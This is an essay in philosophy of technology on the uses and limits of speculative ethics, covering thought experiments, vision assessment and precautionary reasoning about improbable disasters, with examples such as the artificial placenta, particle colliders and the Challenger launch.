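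Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, defend speculative cases against the growing pressure on bioethicists to show that their work affects policy or clinical practice. They describe two ways speculation can clarify present questions, by testing intuitions and principles and by making existing problems more visible.

Their example of testing a principle involves no technology. James Rachels wanted to know whether killing is in itself worse than letting die, which matters for the ethics of euthanasia. He imagined two men, Smith and Jones, who would each gain money from the death of a six-year-old cousin. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls unconscious into the water, and Jones lets him drown. The motives and the results are the same. If Jones is no less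 to blame than Smith, killing seems to be no worse in itself than letting die.

Johnson and Romanis accept that Rachels's case omits a doctor's obligations, a patient's reasons and much else, and that it relies on a doubtful step from two acts being equally wrong to two others being equally permissible. They reply that anyone can put the missing details back and see whether the judgement changes. If adding a detail changes it, that detail matters. The method is sound, and the case is good evidence against the claim that killing is always worse than letting die, but it leaves open what doctors should do.

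Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) gives three reasons to keep thinking speculatively about emerging technologies. Speculation can bring out critical values that people would otherwise not heed, open up new ways of framing an issue, and let people raise questions they would otherwise not ask. She considers the last reason perhaps the most important. She discusses mainly computing, but draws on lessons from the development of environmental ethics.

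A well-known case from environmental ethics shows how a thought experiment can reveal a neglected value. Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth, who destroys every living thing he can before he dies. He deprives no other person of anything, now or later. Anyone who thinks he acts wrongly must therefore value living things for some reason other than their benefit to people. They may not have noticed this while conservation also served human interests.

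Michelfelder's reasons concern what speculation can do. A critic may still ask whether history, fieldwork or talking to patients would do it as well.

### The artificial placenta

Johnson and Romanis' main example of an imagined technology that makes a present problem visible is the artificial placenta, a device that would continue gestating a fetus outside the body. In its current form, the device cannot replace pregnancy, and they note that many feminist writers on the subject openly acknowledge this. These writers imagine the device in today's hospitals and under today's laws, and ask how people would use it.

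Romanis and other colleagues had earlier imagined the device in a health system that treats pregnancy as a conflict between the interests of the pregnant person and those of the fetus. Staff there could use it to coerce pregnant people, for example by threatening to remove the fetus if they disapproved of a patient's behaviour. Claire Horn imagined white women choosing which risks to take in becoming parents, while Black women were coerced into gestation outside the womb. Several authors have used the device to show that abortion rights are vulnerable in some jurisdictions because of how the law constructs them.

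Each scenario can support a claim about the present or a prediction, and the two need different evidence.

| Subject | Claim about the present | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict between patient and fetus | Thinking of pregnancy as a conflict encourages coercive care | Hospitals will use artificial placentas to coerce patients |
| Racial inequality | Black women have less real choice in pregnancy care than white women | Hospitals will press the device on Black women and offer it to white women as a choice |
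| Abortion law | Some abortion rights depend on the state of medical technology | The device will shrink those rights |

The abortion example works best because anyone can check its claim about the present by reading the law. Suppose a statute permits abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb. If doctors could keep a fetus alive from the tenth week, the right would end at ten weeks, although the pregnant person's reasons for wanting it would be the same. The statute therefore already ties the right to what neonatal medicine can do, even if nobody ever builds technology that could keep such a young fetus alive. This dependence is easy to overlook while the age at which a fetus can survive hardly changes.

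The other two scenarios magnify coercion and inequality in present pregnancy care. A doctor who sees patient and fetus as opponents cannot at present separate them, which limits where that attitude can lead. Imagining the device removes the limit, so readers can see what the attitude would permit. This is also an example of Michelfelder's reframing, since Romanis and her colleagues conclude that medicine should stop understanding pregnancy as a conflict. The scenarios are not evidence that pregnancy care is coercive or unequal. That evidence has to come from studies of present care, and Johnson and Romanis point to a considerable body of work on race, class and reproductive technology. Horn's scenario assumes the inequality, so it gives readers who doubt it no reason to change their minds.

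One objection is that society will have changed by the time such a device arrives, perhaps in a century. Johnson and Romanis reply that this matters only if the scenario is meant to guide decisions about the device at that point. They are right, but a writer who relies on this reply when using the artificial placenta to criticise present care cannot also cite the scenario as a reason to regulate the device soon, unless they add evidence about how the technology is progressing.

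### What a story adds to a bare case

In *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, Stoner (2020) argues that speculative ethics should examine values rather than policies for imaginary technologies. He thinks a one-paragraph case is enough to challenge a belief that someone can state precisely. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, a violinist needs the use of your kidneys to stay alive, and most readers judge that he has no right to them. Their judgment counts against the belief that a right to life entails a right to life support. With emerging technologies, however, people often cannot say which of their beliefs are at issue. Stoner recommends fiction for these subjects because readers have to imagine living in unfamiliar circumstances and see them from several points of view.

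His example is Eileen Gunn's short story "Stable Strategies for Middle Management". Margaret, an office worker, wants to be the boss. With her employer's support she buys a genetic enhancement called the No. 2 Insect Option. Her tongue turns into a stiletto and her eyes become compound, and she notices that she used to be more patient and more interested in other things. By the end she has bitten her boss's head off and reckons that this will help her career. The enhancement has done what she bought it for, but Stoner expects readers to judge that it has made her life worse. From this he argues as follows:

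1. Margaret's present values are a poor fit for her.
2. The better she becomes at pursuing them, the less likely she is to outgrow them.
3. Nearly everyone resembles her in both respects.
4. So radical enhancements would probably be a mistake for the rest of us too, even if they worked perfectly.

For step 3 he cites research by Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who found that people of every age report having changed a lot but expect to change little in the future. He adds that at 16 he would gladly have remade his body and mind for soccer, which he gave up before he was 18.

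Readers of the story doubt that promotion is good for the office worker who takes a drug to win it, because they have followed her reasons and met friends of hers who want other things. A bare case would probably hide this doubt, since if we knew only that she took the drug to win promotion, we would have no reason to question whether it was good for her.

But a story cannot justify the "probably" in step 4. Gunn chose an enhancement that changes Margaret's desires along with her abilities. Another author could have written about a woman who gains two hundred healthy years and uses them to change her mind repeatedly. Stoner replies that narrow enhancements like Margaret's are less speculative than general ones, and that even the wish for eternal youth may be one that people should outgrow. The first reply is a forecast about which enhancements will arrive, although his method was supposed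 not to need specific forecasts. He can fairly claim to have distinguished getting what one wants from remaining able to want something else. People can use that distinction to judge ordinary ambitions, whatever happens in genetics.

In *Science fiction and ELSI* (ethical, legal and social issues), Greely finds science fiction only occasionally valuable as prediction. He thinks it more often helps by indicating a technology's likely social consequences, or by giving readers a distant setting in which to explore deep questions about humanity. Only the last use involves no forecasting, because claims about likely consequences need evidence about how people would behave.

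### Which theories can a strange case test?

Hansson argues that an example, however bizarre, is relevant to a theory if and only if it concerns events or situations that the theory is intended to cover. Studying butterflies cannot refute a theory about how birds fly. Similarly, if an ethical theory is meant only for human beings, an example about creatures who differ from humans in some crucial respect cannot count for or against it.

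He complains that philosophers usually assume, without argument, that moral theories apply to virtually any imaginable situation where intelligent beings make choices. They also assume that human intuitions remain reliable in such situations, which is doubtful because moral concepts developed to deal with choices that people actually face.

Hansson supports this doubt with warnings from W. V. Quine and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Quine, discussing what it takes to remain the same person in unprecedented circumstances, objected to the idea that words have a logical force "beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Wittgenstein held that if we imagine certain facts to be different, we can no longer imagine applying some of our concepts, because the rules for using them have no counterpart in the new circumstances. People can tell whether the woman who comes home in the evening is the one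 who left in the morning, but that practice doesn't settle what to say if two of her come home.

Hansson would still allow unrealistic examples in moral theory. He calls it equally respectable to explore theories with unlimited or restricted scope, provided that authors state the scope and preferably justify it. He also warns that adding a feature to a theory so that it can handle unrealistic examples may make the theory less plausible in real life.

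Defenders answer with an argument from the philosopher Adrian Walsh, whom Johnson and Romanis quote. Walsh holds that if an argument relies centrally on a general moral principle, it is fair to test the principle's generality even against "modally bizarre" scenarios, which may not be possible at all. This is largely compatible with the scope criterion. Someone who says that killing is always worse than letting die has claimed unlimited scope, so every case is relevant. They can narrow the claim to human medicine, but then they need a reason for drawing the line there, since otherwise the restriction only protects the principle from a counterexample.

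Walsh's answer does not address the reliability of intuitions. A case can fall within a theory's scope even if nobody's intuitions about it are very reliable. This is hardly a problem for the artificial placenta scenarios, because their patients, doctors and courts are like the ones we know. Gunn's story is stranger, but readers are mostly judging ambition, which they understand. A case would be a harder test if people had to judge the strange element itself.

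### Duplicated minds

Hansson's own example is personal identity. He says that cases of uploaded, duplicated and teletransported minds can count against an account of personal identity if the concept has to cover every conceivable conscious being, but are irrelevant if it covers only the types of creatures we know. Suppose that a machine records everything in a woman's brain, destroys the brain and starts two digital copies, each with her memories, character and plans. This case can be used to test the principle that a person survives as anyone who continues her memories and character in this way.

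1. By the principle, the woman is the same person as the copy on the left.
2. By the principle, she is also the same person as the copy on the right.
3. If both are true, the two copies are the same person as each other.
4. But they are two people, since one could be switched off while the other went on.
5. So the principle is false as it stands.

This argument relies only on the logic of identity and the stipulation that both copies qualify, not on intuitions about uploading. A follower of Hansson could reply that the principle was meant only for beings who cannot be duplicated. That restriction is reasonable, and a court could still apply the principle to a patient with dementia. Even so, the principle's defender learns from the case that the principle works for ordinary humans partly because each of them has at most one successor, a condition nobody had stated.

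The case is less useful for finding out what people value in their own survival. Suppose the woman is dying, and the copies would finish her book and comfort her children. She could regard the scan as a way of surviving or as a death that leaves behind two helpful strangers. The scenario separates her own continued existence from the existence of someone who carries on her projects, much as the experience machine separated achievement from experience. But people's fear of death and concern for their own future developed in a world where nobody had two successors. So did their practices of marriage, debt and punishment, and it isn't clear whether both copies would be married to her husband or liable for her debts. Thoughtful people could agree on every fact and still disagree about all this, and a confident intuition either way is weak evidence about what matters.

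In this hard case, Walsh is right about testing principles, and Quine and Wittgenstein are right to distrust the verdicts. Their warnings also apply to people who promote uploading. Hansson quotes an author who wrote that uploading a brain to a computer could achieve "a type of immortality". If the ordinary concept of survival has no settled application to uploaded minds, that author is no more justified in calling the result immortality than a sceptic is in calling the procedure death.

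### Exploratory philosophy instead of applied ethics

Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, proposed a compromise in a 2010 paper in *NanoEthics*. He would keep speculative reflection but call it exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics, which is supposed to guide decisions in particular fields. A German version of the paper appears in his book *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (2012).

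Grunwald first uses the distinction to answer Nordmann and Rip's argument from opportunity costs. They had counted all speculative work on nanotechnology as applied ethics, but according to Grunwald much of it came from the philosophy of technology, anthropology, the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence. He argues that the visions drew researchers from these fields to the subject, so the total amount of work on it grew, and speculative work did not simply replace other work. He does not count the newcomers or say what they would otherwise have worked on, so we don't know how much other work was displaced.

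He agrees with the critics that speculation risks being arbitrary. A typical argument depends on a chain of possibilities: somebody may develop a product, people may use it in a certain way, and this may have a certain effect. At each stage the opposite might happen, and there is often no reason to expect one outcome rather than the other, so advice based on such a chain would be arbitrary.

Grunwald's solution is to let the purpose of the work depend on how speculative its subject is. Whether companies may put nanoparticles in food is a concrete question, and regulators can use an answer when they write labelling rules. Early work on human enhancement can instead clarify concepts, identify rights that might be affected, and make explicit the view of human beings underlying a scenario. The more speculative the subject, the less the work can guide action, but Grunwald thinks it can still prepare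 concepts and questions for an applied ethics that may be needed later, and teach people about the present. The debate on enhancement, for instance, led to closer study of doping in sport and everyday life.

The name "exploratory philosophy" matters less than the change in what readers may expect from such work. But Grunwald does not keep entirely to his own division, because he also says that early reflection can affect present decisions, such as which research to fund. His example is the stem cell debate, in which people weighed the rights of embryos against very uncertain hopes of treating serious diseases in ten or fifteen years. That was a practical decision, and how much the hopes should have counted depended on how likely the treatments were. Exploratory philosophy therefore needs a way to examine claims about the future whenever someone wants to use its results in a decision.

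### Vision assessment

For this Grunwald relies on vision assessment. Nobody can compare a vision with the future it describes, but people construct visions in the present, out of present knowledge, hopes and interests, and analysts can examine those. Ferrari (2013), in *From Nanoethics to the Normativity of Technological Visions*, divides the method into two steps:

1. Take the vision apart into the elements from which somebody built it, such as knowledge, uncertainties, ad hoc assumptions and values.
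2. Judge how plausible these elements are, and how reasonable the whole scenario is compared with alternative ones.

Grunwald also recommends confronting opposed visions with each other, partly by bringing their supporters together in workshops where they have to defend their premises.

Applied to uploading, the first step yields at least four elements: the technological claim that machines will be able to capture what goes on in a whole brain, the assumption that a brain resembles digital hardware whose contents can be moved, the philosophical claim that the resulting copy would be the same person, and the value judgement that such a continuation is worth having. In the second step, scientific evidence bears on the first two. Hansson knew of no credible proposal, as of 2020, for a non-destructive interface with more than a minuscule fraction of the brain's activity, and he regards the comparison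 with digital hardware as a gross misrepresentation. Such evidence does not bear on the philosophical claim or the value judgement, which people can still discuss whether or not uploading ever becomes feasible.

In 2007 Nordmann asked ethicists to assess visions, but by 2010 he objected to the method. Ferrari reports that he thought it rested on the visionaries' own confidence that people can shape the future with present-day instruments. He proposed instead a "forensics of wishing", in which analysts remain critical observers and study the texts that produce promises and expectations. Some later work goes beyond observation. *Transformative Vision Assessment and 3-D Printing Futures* (2023) describes a form of vision assessment that also tries to change the debate about the visions it analyses. But an observer who publishes a finding that a promise is baseless changes the debate too. A funding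 body deciding on a grant also needs a judgement of plausibility, which a study of wishes would not supply.

A more troubling problem is whose visions analysts choose to study. *The Futures Circle* (Mehnert, 2024) offers a framework for reading imagined futures as reflections of existing knowledge, values and attitudes. But Martin Sand observes in *On "not having a future"* that technology assessment has given much of its attention to the visions of rather elitist visionaries. Analysts who study only those visions will mostly learn what prominent promoters care about. The artificial placenta scenarios partly avoid this problem because they centre on patients with little power over their own care.

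### From a value to a recommendation

The Oxford Martin School's *Speculating about technology in ethics* considers a pill that is completely safe and effective against fatigue, and asks whether a surgeon should have to take it. According to the paper, such an example can support interesting theoretical conclusions but leaves limited scope for practical recommendations. A reader might well conclude that a surgeon's duty to patients can extend to taking a drug. But a hospital could not require surgeons to take a real pill on that basis, because it would first have to find out how safe the pill was, and the example simply assumes that it is safe.

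Stoner makes the same point with a story in which a terrorist has hidden a bomb that will kill a million people, and torture is the only reliable way to find it. Someone who would permit torture in this case should conclude that torture is not wrong in every conceivable situation. He calls it "philosophical malpractice" to conclude that governments should authorise torture, since real situations are nothing like the story.

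Clarifying values also does not show that preparation is urgent. Showing that societies should prepare for artificial placentas now requires evidence that the devices are coming, roughly when, and that early preparation would achieve more than later preparation. An imagined case can change how much a person thinks is at stake. Someone who learns from the experience machine that they care about contact with reality will regard a future spent in simulations as a greater loss than before. In an expected-value comparison, however, they still have to multiply that loss by its probability, and the thought experiment provides no evidence about that. No forecast is necessary when the value concerns something that already exists. A legislature that realizes, by considering the artificial placenta, that its abortion law depends on the progress of neonatal medicine can amend the law this year, and its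 reason for doing so would be just as good if nobody ever built the device.

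## Precaution and the threshold for taking a possible disaster seriously

Some defenders of speculative ethics hold that if a possible disaster would be bad enough, people need very little evidence of its likelihood to take it seriously. Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff argued this way in the opening chapter of the 2007 collection *Nanoethics*, in a passage that Hansson quotes. They wrote that if a political course could lead to a war that would kill millions, we would have a moral obligation to consider that possibility seriously, "no matter how remote". They said the same of advanced nanotechnology.

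This is a strong argument for taking a first look. Considering a possible war takes a few people's time, while overlooking it could lead to millions of deaths, and nobody can responsibly dismiss a possibility they have never considered. Lin and Allhoff's supporting argument is weaker. They listed inventions that people once believed impossible or impractical, including aeroplanes and personal computers, and suggested treating most nanotechnology scenarios "as reasonable until proven otherwise". But every invention on the list succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often such scenarios come true.

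Roache illustrated her point about improbable but very harmful outcomes with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator then under construction near Geneva. She noted that the extremely slim chance of its destroying the Earth had led to a lawsuit to stop it. The lawsuit is not evidence that the worry was justified. Hansson gives a major reason for dismissing the worry, which is that particles from space with the same or higher energies constantly hit the Earth and have not destroyed it.

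### The parts of a precautionary principle

Lin, Allhoff and Roache all appealed to precaution. A precautionary principle is a rule that permits or requires protective action before anyone has proved a threat. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson pointed out that the many versions of this rule share a structure. Each has a damage condition, which sets how bad the possible effect must be, and a knowledge condition, which sets how much people must know about the link between the activity and the effect. Each also names a remedy, which could range from more research to a ban.

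The table breaks down three positions from this debate and, for comparison, a 1995 French law quoted in *Living with Uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005).

| Position | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and Allhoff | Great disruption, or millions of deaths | A bare possibility | Serious consideration |
| Weckert and Moor | Serious harm | A credible threat | An appropriate remedy |
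| Roache | Any harm, weighed by its size | Any probability, weighed by its size | Whatever has the best net benefits |
| The French law | Grave and irreversible damage to the environment | A risk, even without scientific certainty | Effective and proportionate measures at an acceptable cost |

The end of the world would satisfy every damage condition in the table, so in extreme cases the dispute is over the knowledge condition. The remedies also differ, and a bare possibility may justify a little thought without justifying a ban. Lin and Allhoff asked only for consideration. Someone who cites their argument to support halting a research programme keeps their knowledge condition but substitutes a far more restrictive remedy, which is a version of what Nordmann called foreshortening the conditional.

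### Credible threats and unlikely ones

John Weckert and James Moor set the stricter knowledge condition. They wanted precaution to apply only to credible threats, which there is some specific reason to expect beyond the fact that nobody has ruled them out. Roache objects that this leaves out some unlikely disasters that cost-benefit analysis would count. Her objection is awkward for a precautionary principle, which people usually prefer to cost-benefit analysis because it is more cautious.

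Her objection succeeds if "credible" means "fairly probable", but a threat can be credible and still improbable. A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth this century, yet craters and measured orbits are specific reasons to expect an impact eventually, so Weckert and Moor could accept the threat as credible. The dispute remains over disasters that nobody has any specific reason to expect but nobody can exclude.

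Someone might deal with those disasters by setting a very low threshold of probability for taking them seriously. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For the Space Shuttle, one of his examples, NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, with a crew of seven. If the acceptable risk falls in proportion to the number of people who would die, then for all eight billion people it should be about 1 in 114 trillion. For threats to the whole species, Price proposes a much looser limit of roughly 1 in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation, and calls it a very crude upper bound. Even at that rate, the expected number of deaths from taking such a risk once would be 800.

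Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 114 trillion for an event that has never happened, and the chance that an expert's safety argument contains a mistake is almost certainly greater. People who applied the proportional rule literally could therefore never dismiss any coherent story about human extinction.

In the debate about colliders, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises scientists for arguing that an experiment should proceed because the risk of catastrophe appears fairly low, without comparing that risk with a threshold set in advance. It also doubts that people will ever agree on a threshold such as 1 in 100 billion billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that after the theorist John Ellis gave a talk to colleagues at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, an audience member remarked that he had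 "very wisely" not pronounced the word "probability". One reason to avoid the word is that the public may mistake an upper limit on the risk for an estimate of it. The argument from particles in space is more useful than a limit or an estimate, because it removes the reason for thinking that the collisions are dangerous.

Price considers the complaint that his principle would prohibit almost anything if someone described a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. Price calls the complaint reasonable and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the complaint does not affect AI, because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. That answer depends on those probabilities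 being reliable, which *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* disputes, and it does not address the complaint in cases where the chances really are tiny.

### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson calls an argument a mere possibility argument if it draws a practical conclusion only from the fact that something could happen. He set out the form in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). The negative version is:

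1. Action A can lead to outcome B.
2. B should not happen.
3. So nobody should do A.

The positive version replaces the second line with "B should happen" and concludes that someone should do A. With this kind of reasoning, opponents of nanotechnology can argue that it should stop because it could lead to mind control, and supporters can argue equally well that it should continue because it could lead to devices that clear blocked arteries.

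Some arguments of this form are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him to stop because it might be loaded. There is no reason at all to think it is loaded, but he should listen because everyone knows what a loaded pistol does, he gives up only a joke by stopping, and nobody can think of a comparable danger in putting the pistol down.

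Hansson compares this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that would carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might prove toxic after many years of use. The argument has the same form but is much less persuasive. The devices might also cure diseases better than present treatments do, so stopping the research could also harm people.

Hansson's main complaint is that people can construct such arguments against almost any action. Any new medicine might have lethal side effects that nobody predicted, any new device might help terrorists, and almost any action might start a quarrel that grows into a war. People who acted on all these possibilities could do nothing. In practice, people act on the few that others bring to their attention, and Hansson warns that this selection will be biased if rich or passionate campaigners are active on only one side.

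The polywater scare of 1969 shows how precaution can go wrong. Polywater was supposedly a form of water that grew at the expense of ordinary water under any conditions found in the environment. If it had escaped, it would have replaced all the natural water on Earth and destroyed all life. Hansson reports that people proposed precautions against it, although its alleged properties were highly implausible to a chemist, and that researchers soon showed it did not exist. He sees no obvious reason to single out polywater from all the other chemical doomsday stories people could invent. King and colleagues invent one about a synthetic chemical that starts a chain reaction and destroys the ozone layer. They say it would be ridiculous to ban all chemical synthesis for fear of it, and Hansson points out that such a ban would end the development of new medicines.

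### When both options might end in disaster

Suppose a government has to decide whether to allow a line of medical research. If it allows the research, there is a one-in-a-million chance that an accident will kill all eight billion people. If it refuses, there is the same chance that everyone will die from a disease that the research would have made curable.

A strict rule against doing anything that might lead to human extinction forbids both options, but the government has to take one of them. Manson compared this kind of reasoning with Pascal's wager, in which the possibility of a god who rewards belief seems to justify believing, even though a god might instead punish belief.

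Comparing expected losses avoids the contradiction. Each option carries an expected loss of 8,000 lives, so the risk of extinction gives the government no reason to prefer either. Hansson makes the same point without numbers. If an opposite possibility is exactly as urgent as the first, it defeats the argument against the action but does not show that the action should go ahead. The government can then decide on ordinary grounds, such as the cost of the research and the number of patients it would help.

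The risk of extinction can affect the decision again only if further evidence shows that it differs between allowing the research and refusing it. If safety tests put the chance of an accident that kills everyone at three in a million, allowing the research has an expected loss of 24,000 lives, compared with 8,000 for refusing it. The research would then need ordinary benefits worth more than 16,000 lives. Much smaller differences could also change the decision. If the research would save 1,000 patients, an extinction risk one in eight million higher for allowing it than for refusing it would cancel that benefit.

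Because of this sensitivity, it matters whether the government knows that the two risks are equal, as it does in the example, or merely cannot tell which is greater. Usually people know neither figure. If each risk could be anywhere between zero and two in a million, the true difference could be as much as 16,000 expected lives in either direction. The government still has no reason to favour one option, but it has a good reason to pay for research into the risks, provided that it could learn something from it. The symmetry problem is therefore a reason not to act on a bare possibility, but often a reason to investigate it, which supports Lin and Allhoff's modest remedy. But people can invent possibilities without limit, and the symmetry problem does not help them choose which to investigate.

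### Which possibilities pass

Hansson suggests two ways to weed them out. One is to look for an opposite effect of the same action. Someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could attack with them, but armies could also use them to gather reliable intelligence, which might make war less likely. The other is to ask whether the feared outcome is just as likely without the action. Critics warned of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Hansson replies that any useful new technology could be expected to create such a divide, including whichever one was funded instead of nanotechnology.

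Together with the pistol example and the symmetry problem, these checks suggest three requirements for acting on a possible disaster. Someone has to specify a mechanism for it, there should be no equally good argument on the other side, and the remedy should be proportionate to the threat.

The mechanism matters most, because it gives a reason to expect the harm from one option and not from the other. Hansson illustrates this with the claim that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes autism. Studies found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has described a plausible way for the vaccine to cause it. The vaccine could still conceivably cause autism, but only in the sense that riding a merry-go-round could, or that the vaccine could protect against autism.

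The table applies the first two requirements to some of the cases.

| Possible disaster | Mechanism | Comparable danger in preventing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A visitor shoots himself as a joke | The pistol is loaded | None |
| The shuttle *Challenger* explodes | Cold weather makes the seals in its booster rockets fail | None, since a delay costs only time and money |
| Polywater replaces all water | It converts ordinary water, which is chemically implausible | Little if the ban covers one substance, a great deal if it covers chemical research |
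| The collider destroys the Earth | Its collisions set off the disaster, although similar collisions happen naturally | None that is obvious |
| Drug-carrying devices poison patients | Nobody has specified one | Patients go without a better treatment |

The collider shows why explaining how a disaster would happen isn't enough reason to take it seriously. Its opponents could say what they feared, and leaving the machine off carried no comparable danger, but the evidence counted against their explanation.

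The *Challenger* disaster is the clearest case of a danger that met the threshold. Six months before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the shuttle's seals, warned his managers of a catastrophe. On the evening before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. All seven crew members died. Price uses the case in *Big bang, low bar* to support his principle about improbable disasters, but the danger was not especially improbable. He notes that NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches. The managers ignored a credible threat, and Weckert and Moor's principle would have required them to postpone the launch.

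Engineers could inspect the shuttle's seals, but these requirements are harder to meet for a technology that nobody has built. Hansson observes that people describe hypothetical nanotechnologies only by their functions. The phrase "a device that controls minds" describes what the device would do but not how it would work, so scientists have nothing to check. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, argues more generally that assessing outcomes works poorly during basic research and first proofs of concept. At that stage, de Jong recommends studying the visions and concepts that surround the technology, and leaving its particular consequences until there is more to examine.

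But one of de Jong's own examples, quantum computing, shows that an early assessment can succeed. A quantum computer would use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. Although nobody had a scalable prototype in 2025, people already had good reason to fear for computer security. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor had published a method that a large quantum computer could use to break widely used kinds of encryption, and other mathematicians could check the method without having the machine. The remedy is to switch to different kinds of encryption, which is laborious but carries no comparable danger.

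Unlike with the mind-control device, the harm in this case follows from the function itself. Any machine that could perform the calculation could break the codes, whatever its design. With most imagined technologies, the harm depends on details that nobody knows yet. Shor's method shows only that such a machine could do this harm. Whether and when anyone will build one is a separate question that needs the kind of technical evidence Nordmann asked for.

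Dupuy and Grinbaum object that people who do not know how great the damage would be cannot say which measures would be proportionate to it or what adequate prevention would cost. This rules out an exact calculation, but people can still prefer cheap, reversible measures while the evidence is weak and reserve expensive ones for threats with a well-supported mechanism.

Reversing a precaution may be harder than it sounds, though. In the early 1980s, countries around the world banned men who have sex with men for life from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Blood tests later made the lifetime ban unnecessary, but Hansson found that many countries still applied it in 2020. The ban made donors scarcer and may have encouraged discrimination. It would have been sensible to set a review date when the bans were introduced.

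If several possible disasters pass all these checks, someone has to rank them. Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, proposes judging their seriousness by their novelty, whether their effects are limited in space or time, and whether they interfere with complex systems. He would then look for a course of action that people could defend in retrospect.

### Reputation and neglected risks

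Asking scientists to judge a mechanism is useful only if they are willing to look at it. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, which became a book chapter in 2024, argues that they often avoid doing so for fear of losing their standing. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. Extreme technological risks are likely to be novel and rare, with little data, so whoever identifies one will have to speculate at the edge of accepted science.
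2. Scientists lose standing if they take disreputable ideas seriously, even with an open mind.
3. So they avoid some of these ideas without examining the evidence.
4. A lack of scientific interest in a risk is therefore weak evidence that the risk is negligible.

Price calls the situation in the third step a reputation trap. People outside it avoid the subject, and people inside it cannot argue their way out because their colleagues already regard them as disreputable. In ordinary science the truth usually emerges in the end. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were ridiculed before they won a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and patients presumably had to wait longer for better treatment. Price points out that if someone had identified a new route to a pandemic, a similar delay might kill millions of people.

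Price had this problem in mind in 2012, when he, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn were planning a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. Price remarked that some of the topics seemed "a bit flakey", and Rees replied that this was why the project was important. They hoped that the university's reputation would make it safer for researchers to find out which neglected risks needed attention.

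Price's main evidence comes from cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench. Most attempts to repeat the result failed, and within months the subject was disreputable. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in 1994 that refereed journals almost never published the field's papers, so the work did not get normal criticism from outside. He also wrote that its researchers felt under siege and rarely criticised each other, and that crackpots flourished. If Goodstein was right, excluding a field can help cause the low standards that seem to justify excluding it. Something similar could happen to people who study an unfashionable threat.

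This is a good reason not to treat scientists' silence as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to lower the threshold for everyone. Cold fusion is a possible benefit that scientists may have missed, and Price doesn't show that they have ignored any particular catastrophe for the same reason. He also concedes that fringe proposals have failed far more often than they have succeeded. In 2015 he thought that fraud and measurement error were increasingly unlikely explanations for the results of Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor. Rossi's American backers later said that they had been unable to reproduce those results. Messinger and colleagues, some of whom work in the field, report that cold fusion research has since had a modest revival with government funding in the United States and the European Union, but this does not vindicate Rossi's reactor.

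A bad reputation is some evidence against an idea, but a scientist who checks it anyway may be doing something useful. The physicist Edward Teller took a reasonable position at a workshop on cold fusion in October 1989. He thought success was improbable and talk of practical uses completely premature, but he supported more research because a real effect would be a great discovery.

### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

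The philosopher Hans Jonas defended precaution without calculating expected value. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology affects the distant future on a scale that earlier ethics never had to consider. He concluded that people have a duty to imagine the long-term effects of their actions. He argued that they also have a duty to let what they imagine move them, because people do not spontaneously fear effects that will fall on strangers who do not exist yet.

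Jonas called this method a heuristics of fear. People often discover what they value only when it is threatened, so imagining a loss can teach them what to protect. In this respect his method resembles value clarification, but he also drew a rule of action from it. He argued that when forecasts conflict and humanity's future is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. As Dupuy and Grinbaum explain his view, the stakes are so high that it has become morally irresponsible to assign probabilities to the outcomes, and people must focus on the worst case and make sure that it never happens. Jonas held that no one may gamble with the existence of humanity, even at good odds.

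He also defended people whose warnings turn out to be wrong. In a passage quoted in Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out less badly than they warned, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit".

The main objection to Jonas is that refraining from a technology has a worst case too. Dupuy unintentionally gives an example in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*. He thinks that nanotechnology will probably help people to harness solar energy, and so to escape some of the dangers of fossil fuels, but that it is no less likely to create grave new risks. Someone will want to develop nanotechnology if they focus on a ruined climate, but to stop it if they focus on the new risks.

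Jonas has a partial answer, because he allowed people to take very great risks to avert a supreme evil, though not to gain a supreme good. This would rule out risking humanity's existence for the sake of longer lives or sharper minds. But when either choice could lead to a supreme evil, people cannot use fear to rank the two evils and have to ask which is more likely.

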